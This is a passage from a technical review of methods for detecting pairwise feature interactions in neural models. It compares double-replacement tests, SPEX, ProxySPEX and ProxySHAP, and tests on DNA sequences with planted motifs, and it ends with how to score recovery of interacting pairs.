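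A version of this study appeared at a 2025 conference as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. Its score is named after the Shapley-Taylor index but uses only a single double difference, in which one or both tokens in the pair are replaced with padding and all other tokens stay unchanged. The score is the size of this difference divided by the size of the original output. The full index averages over many contexts, and in a passage of 50 tokens it would give this one a weight of less than 0.1%. Because the score depends only on outputs, its decline with distance reflects how these models respond to padding tokens, not a locality bias in the calculation. There is no ground truth, so the study can't show whether the scores find the right pairs.

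Jumelet and Zuidema suggest two possible explanations for their results. Success on formal languages may not predict success on a language model, or it may be a good predictor and RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical links than they expected. They call the gap between small, controlled tests and large models the attribution generalisation problem and consider it unsolved, but they warn that it would be premature to dismiss synthetic tasks as uninformative. No direct replication or rebuttal of their study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The study forms part of a doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024).

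*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that no single standard can evaluate attribution for models that generate text, because scores for the words of a prompt and scores for the words the model has already written are used to answer different questions. A pair score that passes a test on a classifier would need a new test on a generative model, with the question stated first.

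### Choosing a method and a baseline

For a rule like the generator's XOR, where pairs contribute separately, a pair's interaction can be measured with the rest of the sequence unchanged. The result equals both Shapley indices and needs only four model outputs per pair. A flipped or random bit is still the natural replacement for the original bit. Group ablation is unsuitable here for the reason shown with A–E.

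When an equality rule has many symbols, a random replacement rarely produces a match, so mismatched pairs get weak interactions. With ten equally likely symbols, the string aa has an interaction of 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. The string ac has an interaction of only 0 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.1, although its label depends on the pair just as much. The experimenter can instead replace each symbol in ac with the other. Replacing only the first gives cc, replacing only the second gives aa, and replacing both gives ca, so the interaction becomes 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. This only works if the experimenter has already chosen which pair to test. A test over all pairs should use only sequences with matching symbols or report the two classes separately.

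If several pairs can justify the label, a double difference in the original context can miss all of them. In Hao's string aacb, either a forms a valid pair with b. As long as the other a is present, the interaction of each a with b is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The Shapley interaction index also counts contexts without the other a and gives each of these pairs 1/2, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives them 2/3. The two indices score the pair of a's at −1/2 and −1/3 respectively, and the negative sign correctly indicates that the two are redundant. Averaging over contexts is therefore worth the extra model runs for rules of this kind, though the number of runs needed on long inputs is a separate problem.

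Integrated Hessians can work when the inputs are continuous, as in a time series, but the results on brackets and palindromes give little reason to prefer it for tokens. Archipelago merges overlapping pairs into one group, so it suits rules whose sets of interacting positions don't overlap. Jumelet and Zuidema left Archipelago out of the RoBERTa test because one word can be the parent of several others.

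Natural text and DNA rarely offer a matched replacement. Finding one for brackets required knowing that only the type of bracket mattered, which is close to knowing the rule. A mask token is safe only if the model saw masked inputs during training, a condition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes in its definition of faithfulness. For other models, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) trains a separate generator to edit text while keeping it fluent and close to the text the model was trained on. But if the generator restores a missing bracket from its partner, or fills in a new matching pair, the classifier's output never changes and the measured interaction is zero. Before using any generated replacement, the experimenter should check on known pairs that it changes the label often enough.

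The baseline should also be fixed before the main test. Jumelet and Zuidema tried eight baselines for the Shapley indices on brackets and palindromes, and the best one differed between the languages and RoBERTa. Picking the best of eight on the same sequences used for the final score will overstate how well the method works. With generated data, this is easy to avoid by choosing the baseline on a separate set of sequences that covers all the test distances.

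## Finding pairs in inputs with hundreds of positions

Scoring one pair of positions takes only four model outputs, but scoring every pair in a long input takes much more computation. To test every pair among 1,000 positions by replacement, the experimenter runs the classifier on the original input, on 1,000 copies with one position replaced, and on 499,500 copies with two replaced, for a total of 500,501 runs. The generator's sequences have 200 positions and need 20,101 runs each, or about 181 million runs for 1,000 sequences at each of the nine test distances.

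Exact Shapley interactions take far more computation, because they require the model's output for every subset of positions. An input with 25 positions has 34 million subsets, and one with 200 has about 10⁶⁰. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) evaluate every subset only for inputs with at most 25 features.

In the generated task, testing only the ten lettered tokens would take 56 runs. But someone with a real text doesn't know which tokens to test, so a useful method has to search all positions.

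### Shortlisting positions

The simplest way to test fewer pairs is to score each position, keep the top 20 and test the 190 pairs among them. With occlusion on 1,000 positions, this takes 1,191 runs.

A pair can't be found if either position is missing from the shortlist. For XOR on the input (1,1) with a zero baseline, both Shapley values are 0, so a Shapley shortlist drops the pair. An occlusion shortlist keeps it, but drops a redundant pair such as the two positions under OR. Combining the two shortlists keeps both pairs, but can still fail when a position has several partners. Suppose the output is x_A x_B − x_A x_C and all three positions hold a 1. A's two interactions cancel, so its occlusion score and its Shapley value are both 0. The combined shortlist then omits A and contains only B and C, which don't interact with each other.

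Testing each shortlisted position against all the others is safer and takes at most 999 more runs per position. In the example, testing B this way finds A. It would also help when a method ranks only one of two decisive tokens near the top, as gradient length appeared to do on the LSTM of Bastings and colleagues.

If the scores have a locality bias, shortlisting positions by score will miss distant pairs. The imaginary Method Q gave A a score of only 0.05 at distance 150. If a few dozen filler tokens score higher by chance, A drops off the shortlist, and scoring pairs later cannot recover it.

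Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, limit the computation by sampling a set of words from each prompt and treating only those as input variables. A random sample of 10 words out of 200 would contain both members of a given pair only 0.2% of the time.

### Grouping positions into blocks

Another option is to replace whole blocks. With 50 blocks of 20 positions, testing all pairs of blocks takes 1,276 runs. Finding the two positions within the best pair of blocks takes another 440.

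Block grouping misses any pair that lies inside one block, because it always replaces both positions together. If A and B are placed at random, they share a block 95% of the time at distance 1, about half the time at distance 10, and never from distance 20 onwards. The method therefore favours distant pairs, whereas methods that use a window favour nearby ones. It also has lower resolution, because each pair of blocks covers 400 pairs of positions, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

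Random groups avoid the dependence on distance. If each group of 20 contains positions from anywhere in the sequence, A and B have a 1.9% chance of sharing a group at any distance, and if they do, a second random grouping will usually separate them. SPEX also uses random grouping, but it groups sets of positions instead of single ones.

### How SPEX works

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, treat the search for interactions as a decoding problem. A mask m states which positions stay and which ones the method replaces. The classifier's output for any mask can be written as a Fourier expansion:

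f(m) = Σ_S F(S) × (−1)^(number of positions in S that m keeps)

The sum has one term for each set S of positions, including the empty set. When S is a pair, 4F(S) is the interaction D(T) averaged over all contexts T with equal weight. This average is called the Banzhaf interaction index. When S is a single position, −2F(S) is the average effect of adding that position.

There are 2ⁿ coefficients, so SPEX has to assume that only a few are large (sparsity) and that those few belong to small sets (low degree). The generated task satisfies both assumptions. With random bits as replacements and a perfect classifier, only seven coefficients are nonzero: those for A, B, A–B, E, F, E–F and the empty set.

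The search has four steps:

1. Give each position a random code of eight binary digits. Each of 256 masks corresponds to a selection of these digits, and keeps the positions whose codes have an odd number of 1s among the selected digits.
2. Run the classifier on all 256 masks and transform the outputs into 256 totals, called bins. Every set of positions contributes its coefficient to one bin, which the codes determine. If A has the code 10110010 and B has 01100011, the pair A–B goes into bin 11010001, which has a 1 wherever the two codes differ. If few coefficients are large, most of the large ones will be alone in their bins.
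3. To identify the set behind a large total, repeat the runs with the masks reversed at a chosen group of positions. This changes the sign of A–B's coefficient only if the group contains exactly one of the two. With 200 positions, SPEX uses 40 such groups, and the resulting signs identify the set. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so the decoder can tolerate some wrong signs. In the basic version with the paper's settings, it is guaranteed to succeed if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For a pair, it can therefore tolerate three.
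4. Use three independent sets of codes, so that coefficients that share a bin in one may be separate in another. After decoding a coefficient, subtract it from its bin in all three, which may leave another coefficient alone. Repeat until nothing new appears.

At these settings, SPEX needs 31,488 runs for 200 positions and 43,008 for 1,000. For inputs shorter than about 266 positions, that is more runs than testing every pair directly, but SPEX averages over contexts and can also find larger sets. With 16 bins instead of 256, the run counts fall to 1,968 and 2,688, but large coefficients collide more often.

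### What SPEX recovered

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 examples from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a passage. The researchers used DistilBERT for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions. The features were words in the reviews and DROP, but whole sentences in HotpotQA, so the HotpotQA results can't show interactions within a sentence.

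The main measure is faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts on new random masks. The last column gives the results for a regression with a term for every position and every pair.

| Data | Length | SPEX | LIME | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | not run |
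| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not run |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | not run |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not run |

SPEX clearly improves on LIME, but its faithfulness score doesn't show whether it found a particular pair. In the generated task with random bits, the six coefficients other than the constant all have a magnitude of 1/8, so they contribute equally to the variation. An explanation that included everything except the A–B interaction, the one distant pair, would have a faithfulness of 5/6, or 0.83, which is higher than SPEX's score on long reviews.

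The result for the longest reviews also calls for caution. DistilBERT normally reads at most 512 tokens. Unless Kang and colleagues changed this limit, most words in those reviews had no effect on the output, which would make the task much easier than the length of the reviews suggests.

HotpotQA comes closer to a recovery test, because human annotators marked the sentences required for each answer. For each of the ten strongest interactions, Kang and colleagues calculated the share of its sentences that the annotators had marked. At every number of masks tested, SPEX had a higher average than two methods that fit all sets of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

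But ten interactions could average 50% without any of them joining two marked sentences, if each joined one marked sentence to an irrelevant one. The marks also show what a person needs to answer the question, and the model may have used something else.

Sparsity is difficult to verify this way. SPEX returned 82 coefficients on average for the longest reviews, but it can only return a short list. The 29% of variation it left unexplained could come from a few large interactions it missed or from thousands of small ones. Zhang and colleagues report that models typically use 50 to 150 interactions per input, which supports the sparsity assumption, although their analysis includes only the sampled words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

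### ProxySPEX and its assumption about hierarchy

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by adding a third assumption, hierarchy. If a set has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets should have large coefficients too. For a pair, at least one of the two positions should therefore have a noticeable average effect on its own.

They checked this on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, after running SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. They listed the sets of positions with the largest coefficients, removed one member from each set, and counted how often the smaller set was also on the list. The rate was always above 80%. This alone is weak evidence, because a single position counts as a success whenever the constant term is on the list. A list with the constant, 80 single positions and 19 pairs whose members are all missing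 would still score 81%. A stricter measure rules out such a list, because nearly 100% of the sets could be built up one position at a time with every intermediate set also on the list. Isolated pairs were therefore very rare among the interactions SPEX recovered in these two tasks, neither of which was designed to need a distant pair.

ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Draw masks at random, each keeping about half of the positions, and run the model on them. Butler and colleagues use between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is about 3,100 to 12,200 for 200 positions.
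2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. A decision tree asks one question at a time, such as whether position 23 is present, and each answer leads to another question or a prediction. Boosting adds hundreds or thousands of trees, each trained on the errors that remain.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, which requires no further model runs, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
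4. Optionally, re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the original outputs.

The tests covered reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 features. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a regression without interactions. On the reviews and images, it matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs. Total time fell by less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images, because training the trees also takes time.

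### An isolated XOR pair

Whether an XOR pair violates the hierarchy assumption depends on what replaces the missing bits. The table gives the Fourier coefficients for a perfect XOR classifier.

| Replacement and input | F(A) and F(B) | F(A–B) | Hierarchy holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, both bits are 1 | 0 and 0 | −1/2 | No |
| Flipped bit, bits differ | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | No |
| Random bit, bits differ | −1/8 and −1/8 | 1/8 | Yes |

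For an isolated pair, −2F(A) equals A's Shapley value. Hierarchy therefore fails completely when both positions have a Shapley value of zero, which is also when a Shapley shortlist drops the pair. Flipping bits gives the strongest interaction in the double-replacement test, but it also removes the individual effects that ProxySPEX would use to find the pair.

Those effects matter because trees are built greedily, meaning that at each step the software picks the question that reduces the prediction error most. Under the flipped-bit rule, asking about A alone doesn't reduce the error at all, apart from chance. A question about B becomes useful only after a question about A. With 200 positions, the first question concerns A or B about 1% of the time. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) describes the same difficulty. When other features are present, standard trees will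 probably never include a question about the two that interact.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that greedy trees can't reliably learn an XOR of two features unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the total number of features. They fail because each path through a tree contains few questions. A balanced tree with one mask in each of 12,200 leaves has about 14 questions per path. If the software chose them at random, only about 13% of paths would include A or B.

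Boosting gives the software more chances to find the pair, since some of several thousand trees may happen to split on A. Butler and colleagues tested boosted trees on an artificial function with ten random sets of five features and no effects from smaller sets, and the trees performed poorly. This confirms that the assumption matters, but sets of five are much harder to find than pairs, so the test doesn't show how often ProxySPEX would miss an XOR pair.

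Other informative words can make the problem worse. *MotherTree* (2026) combines parity tasks with distractors that each partly predict the label. Most tree-learning methods got sharply worse when a depth limit left no room for splits on distractors. Depth limits constrain boosted trees less because there are many trees, but the early splits still tend to use words that are strongly predictive on their own.

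With random bits, ProxySPEX should find A and B. Even with 3,100 masks and one random draw per mask, a question about A reduces the error about ten times as much as the best question about an irrelevant position would by chance.

### Searching all pairs with the same masks

Another solution is to consider two questions together. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses XOR to illustrate that looking two questions ahead can recover a pair that a greedy search misses. This requires searching over pairs, but not separate model runs for each one, because every random mask provides information about all pairs.

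To estimate F(A–B), the experimenter subtracts the average output, reverses the sign on masks that keep exactly one of A and B, and averages the results. For a perfect classifier on the generated task, 2,000 masks give a typical error of 0.016. Among the 19,900 pairs, the largest chance value would be about four times that, or 0.06. The true coefficient is 0.5 with flipped bits and 0.125 with random bits, so A–B should stand out in both cases. This method takes a tenth of the runs needed to test every pair directly, and doesn't depend on hierarchy. Real text would need more masks, because many other words also affect the output.

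Kang and colleagues also note that fitting all small sets directly is feasible when the input isn't too long. Their comparison with a regression on all pairs stops at 63 features, though 127 features would require only 8,129 terms. For 1,000 positions, the regression would have 500,501 terms, the same as the number of runs given at the start of this section. But the number of terms determines the size of the calculation, not how often the classifier has to run.

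In a comparison by Thies and colleagues, such a regression was competitive with boosted trees and sometimes more accurate, but the standard fitting method becomes impractical on large inputs.

### Scaling further with ProxySHAP

Like ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP trains boosted trees on random masks, but it calculates the interactions from the trees much faster because it avoids a calculation that can grow exponentially with tree depth. In tests with more than 1,000 features, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX and took less time.

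ProxySHAP gives a pair a score of exactly zero if no path in any tree includes both positions, so an isolated XOR pair that the trees miss would score zero. An optional correction can recover the pair by estimating interactions from the difference between the classifier's outputs and the trees' predictions, which still contains the whole missed interaction.

The correction is noisy, though, and for pairs the bound on its variance grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the runs far outnumber the features. On medium-sized inputs, the correction helped only with more than 10,000 runs. It could reduce accuracy on Splice, a dataset of short DNA sequences.

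The evaluation covers 54 datasets, but at least 32 are tables, whose columns have no meaningful distance between them. For large tables, the correct interactions are known only because the model being explained is made of trees, which may favour a method based on trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method's advantage also held for other kinds of models.

### Whether distance affects the search

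Kang and colleagues break down their SPEX results by input length, and Butler and colleagues break down their ProxySPEX results by dataset and number of masks. Neither paper reports recovery by distance between interacting positions.

Neither algorithm uses the order of the positions. SPEX assigns codes at random, and the trees treat positions as unordered columns. If the classifier responds equally to near and distant pairs under every mask, both algorithms should find near pairs as often as distant ones.

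Distance can still matter because each mask replaces about half of the sequence with mask tokens. The imaginary recurrent classifier loses 1% of a stored bit at every mask token. At distance 150, an average of 74.5 mask tokens would separate A and B, and about 47% of the bit would remain. If the output shrinks in proportion, the pair's coefficient shrinks too, and the method may no longer keep it.

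The experimenter can avoid this on the generated sequences by redrawing the removed fillers and bits at random instead of inserting mask tokens. On natural text, running the double-replacement test with half of the other words masked can show whether the problem occurs. Researchers could also use existing HotpotQA results to calculate recovery by distance, because the data include the location of every marked sentence.

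## Tests on DNA sequences with planted motifs

Regulatory DNA is the part of the genome that controls when genes are active. Proteins called transcription factors bind to motifs in this DNA, each about 6 to 20 bases long. They often bind cooperatively, so the effect of one motif can depend on another one nearby or some distance away. Researchers can create long test inputs with an interacting pair of their choice by planting real motifs from a database in random sequences and labeling each sequence by a known rule. Because a motif covers several positions, pair scores in this field usually refer to whole motifs rather than single bases.

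### Mutating one motif and rescoring the other

Second-order mutagenesis applies the double-replacement test to two DNA bases. Each base has three alternatives, so each pair has nine double mutants, and a sequence of 200 bases requires 179,701 runs. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019) says mutagenesis usually stops at single bases because of this combinatorial explosion.

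*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed with a method called Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM). DFIM scores each position in the original sequence, mutates one base (the source), and computes the scores again. The interaction score between the source and another base is the change in that other base's score. One backward pass through the network scores every position at once, so 601 passes cover all single mutations of a 200-base sequence. For motifs, DFIM replaces the whole source motif with the average frequencies of the four bases and adds up the score changes over the target motif.

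The two-position formula f(x,y) = f(0,0) + ax + by + cxy shows why DFIM works. At x = y = 1, gradient times input gives y a score of b + c. After x changes to 0, the score is b, so the difference is c, the full interaction. With integrated gradients and a zero baseline, the score is b + c/2 before the change and b after it, so the difference is c/2. DFIM can therefore detect XOR even with a per-position method that gives both positions a score of 0. It fails if the gradient is 0 before and after the mutation, as in a saturated network. Greenside and colleagues mainly used DeepLIFT, a backward-pass method designed to handle saturation by comparing the input with a reference sequence.

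DFIM saves little computation when the experimenter already knows where the motifs are. Testing all pairs among five motifs by direct replacement takes only 16 model runs, and the result doesn't depend on an attribution method.

### How well DFIM recovered the planted pair

The simulation had 60,000 random sequences of 200 bases. A third contained one or two copies of the ELF1 motif, a third contained one or two copies of SIX5, and a third contained both motifs. Only the sequences with both were labeled positive. Greenside and colleagues also planted two irrelevant motifs, AP1 and TAL1, in random subsets of all three groups. They placed the motifs at random positions. A small convolutional network classified the held-out sequences perfectly. Among all pairs of planted motifs in the positive sequences, only ELF1–SIX5 pairs had high interaction scores. The vast majority of these were statistically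 significant, and no pairs of any other kind were. The paper does not break down the results for this simulation by distance.

A network can classify every sequence correctly without learning an interaction, although Greenside and colleagues take the perfect accuracy as a sign that theirs learned one. For example, a network could compute the logit as −15, plus 10 if ELF1 is present, plus 10 if SIX5 is present. The logit is then 5 with both motifs and −5 with one, so every label is correct even though the effects are additive. Another network might give the same logits for these sequences but −5 for a sequence with neither motif, which makes the interaction 5 − (−5) − (−5) + (−5) = 10. The training data can't distinguish these networks because every sequence has at least one motif. DFIM's high scores suggest that the trained network did combine the motifs, but the rule doesn't determine how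 large the scores should be. An XOR rule, under which a sequence is positive if it contains exactly one of the motifs, would force the network to combine them.

The irrelevant motifs are also weak controls. A method that gave high pair scores to any two important motifs would have passed the test.

### Motifs that matter without interacting

Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) made this criticism in *Look at the Loss* and built the missing control. Their sequences had 100 bases and contained a GATA1 motif, a TAL1 motif, both or neither, in equal shares. The networks had to predict binding strength, measured in counts. The expected count was 100q in the additive control and 60q^1.5 in the version with an interaction, where q is the binding probability summed over all positions in the sequence. For two perfect motifs and no other matches, q is 2. The additive rule then gives 200 counts,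 the sum of the two motifs' separate effects. The interaction rule gives about 170, which is 50 more than the 120 expected from adding the motifs' separate effects under that rule.

They trained 45 networks on each version, using three architectures, three levels of regularisation and five random seeds. They measured interactions by replacing each motif alone, then both together, with random sequence. In all 45 networks trained on the additive control, the interactions were significantly larger than those at the same positions in shuffled sequences. Comparison with shuffled sequences, which Greenside and colleagues had used to judge significance, therefore does not protect against false interactions.

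One cause was that the networks learned to predict a transformed count, 2√(count + 3/8), a common way to even out noise. For counts of 0, 100 and 200, the transformed values are 1.2, 20.0 and 28.3. A network therefore has to learn an interaction of about −10.5 on the transformed scale to show no interaction in counts. If it outputs 28.0 instead of 28.3 for sequences with both motifs, it shows a false interaction of about −4 counts.

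Motif position also contributed to false interactions, which were strongest when a motif lay near an end of the sequence, where convolutional filters without padding can miss it. In a sequence of 100 bases, two motifs that are far apart must both lie near the ends, so this fault could easily be mistaken for a long-range interaction. Padding the ends with zeros removed the effect of position, though other false interactions remained. The study required a minimum gap between the motifs but does not report results by distance.

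Finkelstein and colleagues then asked whether each learned interaction improves predictions on held-out data. They subtracted the interaction from the network's prediction and tested whether the error grew. The table shows how many of the 45 networks in each condition passed this test.

| Statistical test | Padding | Real interaction | Additive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, sequence by sequence | No | 45 | 1 |
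| Paired, sequence by sequence | Yes | 45 | 19 |
| Unpaired, comparing all errors | No | 45 | 0 |
| Unpaired, comparing all errors | Yes | 45 | 0 |

The unpaired test made no mistakes, but it is less sensitive to small, consistent changes, so it may miss weak interactions. Finkelstein and colleagues caution that its success may not carry over to other settings and recommend checking several architectures.

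Replacing the motifs showed that the networks did combine them, although nothing in the data supported doing so, so the false interactions were not attribution errors. A pair-scoring method that reported such an interaction would describe the network correctly but mislead a biologist. The double-replacement test checks whether the method is right about the network, but a biologist wants to know whether the interaction exists in the data, which the test on held-out data addresses.

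### Interactions up to 75 bases apart in real data

Greenside and colleagues also applied DFIM to a network trained on real binding data for GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1, with inputs of 1,000 bases. Unlike most attribution studies, theirs breaks down the results by distance. They sorted 271,740 pairs of GATA1 and TAL1 motifs into four groups: under 20 bases apart, 20 to 50, 50 to 100, and 100 to 200. Pairs under 20 bases apart had significantly higher scores than each of the other groups. The paper's results section reports some strong interactions at up to 70 bases, while its discussion section gives the limit as 75. A separate study of genetic variants found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 bases away.

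The limit of about 70 bases may come from the network's architecture. The network has five convolutional layers with filters 10 bases wide, so each unit in the last layer depends on 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 bases. Max pooling then keeps the largest value among 25 neighbouring units, which together cover 46 + 24 = 70 bases. If the pooled values feed directly into the output, as the description suggests, the logit is a sum of terms that each depend on at most 70 bases, and two motifs farther apart than that cannot interact in it. The low scores between 100 and 200 bases would then be correct for this network but would not show whether motifs interact at those distances in the cell.

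Another network predicted whether 1,000-base stretches of DNA were accessible to proteins. DFIM measured how single-base variants affected the scores of other bases. For most variants with significant interactions, the strongest was within 10 bases, but some variants had strong interactions at 20 to 200 bases. As a check, Greenside and colleagues compared variants known to alter binding with variants that don't. Those that alter binding had higher interaction scores for all five proteins tested, but the comparison covered only the 15 bases on either side of each variant, so it supports the short-range results more than the long-range ones.

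### Finding the motifs but not the rule

*Beyond Motif Localization* (2026) tests whether per-position scores reflect both the motifs and the rule that generated the data. It evaluates five attribution methods on synthetic DNA whose labels depend on the order, spacing or logical combination of motifs. Its Grammar Satisfiability Score checks whether the signs of the scores satisfy the rule's Boolean logic. The methods located motifs well, but their scores agreed poorly with rules that require several motifs together or depend on context.

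Part of this failure is unavoidable, because AND, OR and a plain average can give two motifs the same Shapley values. The network may also have learned something other than the rule. Under AND, a motif alone has no effect on the label. But in the additive network described above, ELF1 alone raises the logit from −15 to −5, so an accurate method should give it a positive score. A low Grammar Satisfiability Score is evidence against an attribution method only if replacing the motifs shows that the network follows the rule on the scale the method explains.

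The study also replaced the networks' weights with random values step by step, and the attribution maps kept their structure. If a map still highlights the motifs once every weight is random, its success in locating them is weak evidence of what the network learned. A map that keeps its structure in a partly randomised network is less of a problem, since the layers not yet randomised may still detect motifs. Reports of how well a method locates motifs should therefore include the same measurement on a fully random network.

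### Searching across many sequences

Scores from a single sequence are noisy, and pooling many sequences can help. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* (2021) found on synthetic data that attention weights read one sequence at a time suggest many false interactions between motifs, and that pooling them across sequences works better. BaGGLS, which Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026) published after a 2025 preprint, pools attribution scores with a regression:

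1. Compute integrated gradients for every base in every sequence.
2. Run a motif scanner that marks each stretch resembling a known motif.
3. Average the absolute scores within each match, and scale these averages to sum to 1 in each sequence.
4. Multiply the averages of two motifs to get a value for the pair.
5. Predict each sequence's class from the single and pair values. The regression starts from the assumption that most coefficients are close to zero, and that all terms involving an unimportant motif are small together.
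6. Rank the terms by the size of their coefficients.

Lemanczyk and colleagues tested BaGGLS on the motif of the protein REST, which has two halves in a fixed order and at a fixed spacing. They planted it in random sequences of 500 bases and trained five shallow convolutional networks, which reached an average area under the curve of 0.91. The scanner used 755 human motifs, and the regression had 1,500 terms, 745 of them for pairs. Each network had 45 test sets of 2,000 sequences. The correct pair was among the top 20 terms 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a random ranking. The individual halves were in the top 20 in 68.4% and 76.6% of cases. The median rank was 4 for the pair and 15 and 14 for the halves.

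This is a good result for a search among so many noisy candidates. However, the value in step 4 is large whenever both halves have high scores in the same sequence, even if the network only adds their effects, so it doesn't measure an interaction in the network. The REST test has no control with two motifs that matter independently, so it doesn't show whether BaGGLS can distinguish interacting motifs from additive ones. BaGGLS can also miss a real interaction. If integrated gradients gives both members of a pair scores near 0, as under XOR with a zero baseline, their product is near 0 too.

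The test doesn't measure the effect of distance either, because the spacing, which the article does not give in bases, never varies. The regression also has no term for spacing, so it treats two halves at the correct spacing and two halves 300 bases apart as the same pair. Lemanczyk and colleagues acknowledge that spacing, orientation and order matter, and suggest adding terms for known arrangements.

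### From hundreds of bases to thousands

Planted motifs make a harder test than single tokens because they vary from copy to copy and can arise by chance. The networks also resemble those that biologists use. The motif tests revealed problems with sequence ends and transformed outputs that might not have appeared in a task with lettered tokens.

More realistic test sequences have a less certain ground truth. For *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021) took real DNA regions of 400 bases, located the motifs, shuffled the rest of each sequence, and put the motifs back in their original places. This keeps natural combinations and spacings, but nobody knows which motifs interact. The study could therefore score 19 versions of attribution methods only on finding motif bases. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse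 than gradient times input, perhaps because its path runs through mixtures of bases that don't resemble real DNA.

The largest gap in the planted tests is distance. Those with a known pair and a stated length used sequences of 100 to 500 bases, whereas enhancers, which are regulatory elements that increase a gene's activity, can act from many thousands of bases away. Nagai and colleagues describe a trend towards models that take longer sequences as input to capture such effects. They also recommend moving a planted element and averaging the model's response over many random backgrounds, which would measure the effect of distance directly. Simulators such as *inMOTIFin* (2025) already let experimenters control the position and spacing of motifs.

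Longer random sequences contain more chance copies of a planted motif. If all four bases are equally common, an exact 6-base motif appears by chance about once in 4,096 positions, so a sequence of 200 bases contains 0.05 chance copies on average and one of 40,000 bases contains about 10. If a chance copy can take the place of the planted one, replacing the planted copy changes the classifier's output little, and the measured interaction shrinks for the same reason that occlusion fails under OR. The experimenter can use longer motifs, since a 12-base motif has only a 0.2% chance of appearing in 40,000 bases, or scan the background and redraw any chance copies.

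A sequence of 40,000 bases is long enough to plant the same pair of motifs 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 bases apart without forcing the distant pairs towards the ends. Before running any attribution method, the experimenter should calculate the maximum distance at which two bases can interact in the network. The double-replacement test is still necessary, because models that can read distant positions may ignore where elements are, as Cheng and Zhang found for genomic language models.

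## Scoring and reporting the results

These tests produce a score for every position in thousands of sequences, which the experimenter has to reduce to a few numbers. The usual averages can hide a failure to recover an interaction, because a method that finds only one of two interacting positions still gets half the credit.

### How often a method finds both positions

Suppose each sequence has one decisive pair of positions, and two methods both have a precision at 2 of 50%. Method S always ranks the later position in its top two but never the earlier one, so it never recovers the pair. Method T ranks both positions in its top two in half of the sequences and neither in the rest.

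The both-found rate is the share of sequences in which both members of the pair are among the k highest-scoring positions, where k is the number of decisive positions. The experimenter should report it with the separate rates for the earlier and later positions.

| Method | Precision at 2 | Earlier found | Later found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

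Precision at 2 is the average of the rates at which a method finds each of the two positions. If it equals p, the share of sequences in which the method finds both can be anywhere from 2p − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to p. With a precision of 80%, the method finds both in 60% to 80% of sequences. Gradient length had a precision of 51% on one of Bastings and colleagues' LSTMs, so it could have found both in anywhere from 2% to 51% of sequences.

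The share of the total absolute score that falls on decisive positions has the same weakness, since S could reach 100% by putting its whole score on the later position. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) used this share on bird photographs. The researchers assigned the labels at random and altered the images of one class, for example with a watermark, so that only the alteration predicted the label. SHAP did best, with 69% of its score on the relevant region. That region covered 40% of the image on average, so a method that spread its score evenly would have reached 40%.

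A perfect method gives equal scores to the four decisive tokens in the generator's main task, A, B, E and F, so k is 4. The ranking should use absolute values, because matching bits make the correct scores negative. If a saturated network gives every position a score of 0, many sorting routines keep the original order and return positions 1 to 4 every time, which looks like a preference for the start of the sequence. Breaking ties at random prevents this.

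### Chance levels

If a sequence of 200 positions contains one interacting pair, random scores give an expected precision at 2 of 1%. Their chance of ranking both positions in the top two is only 1 in 19,900, the number of possible pairs. Random pair scores have the same chance of ranking the correct pair first. Requiring the top rank is a stricter standard than the average relative rank.

Random scores are an easy standard to beat, however. A method that recognises lettered tokens but can't tell which letters matter does much better:

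| Reference | Precision | A and B both found |
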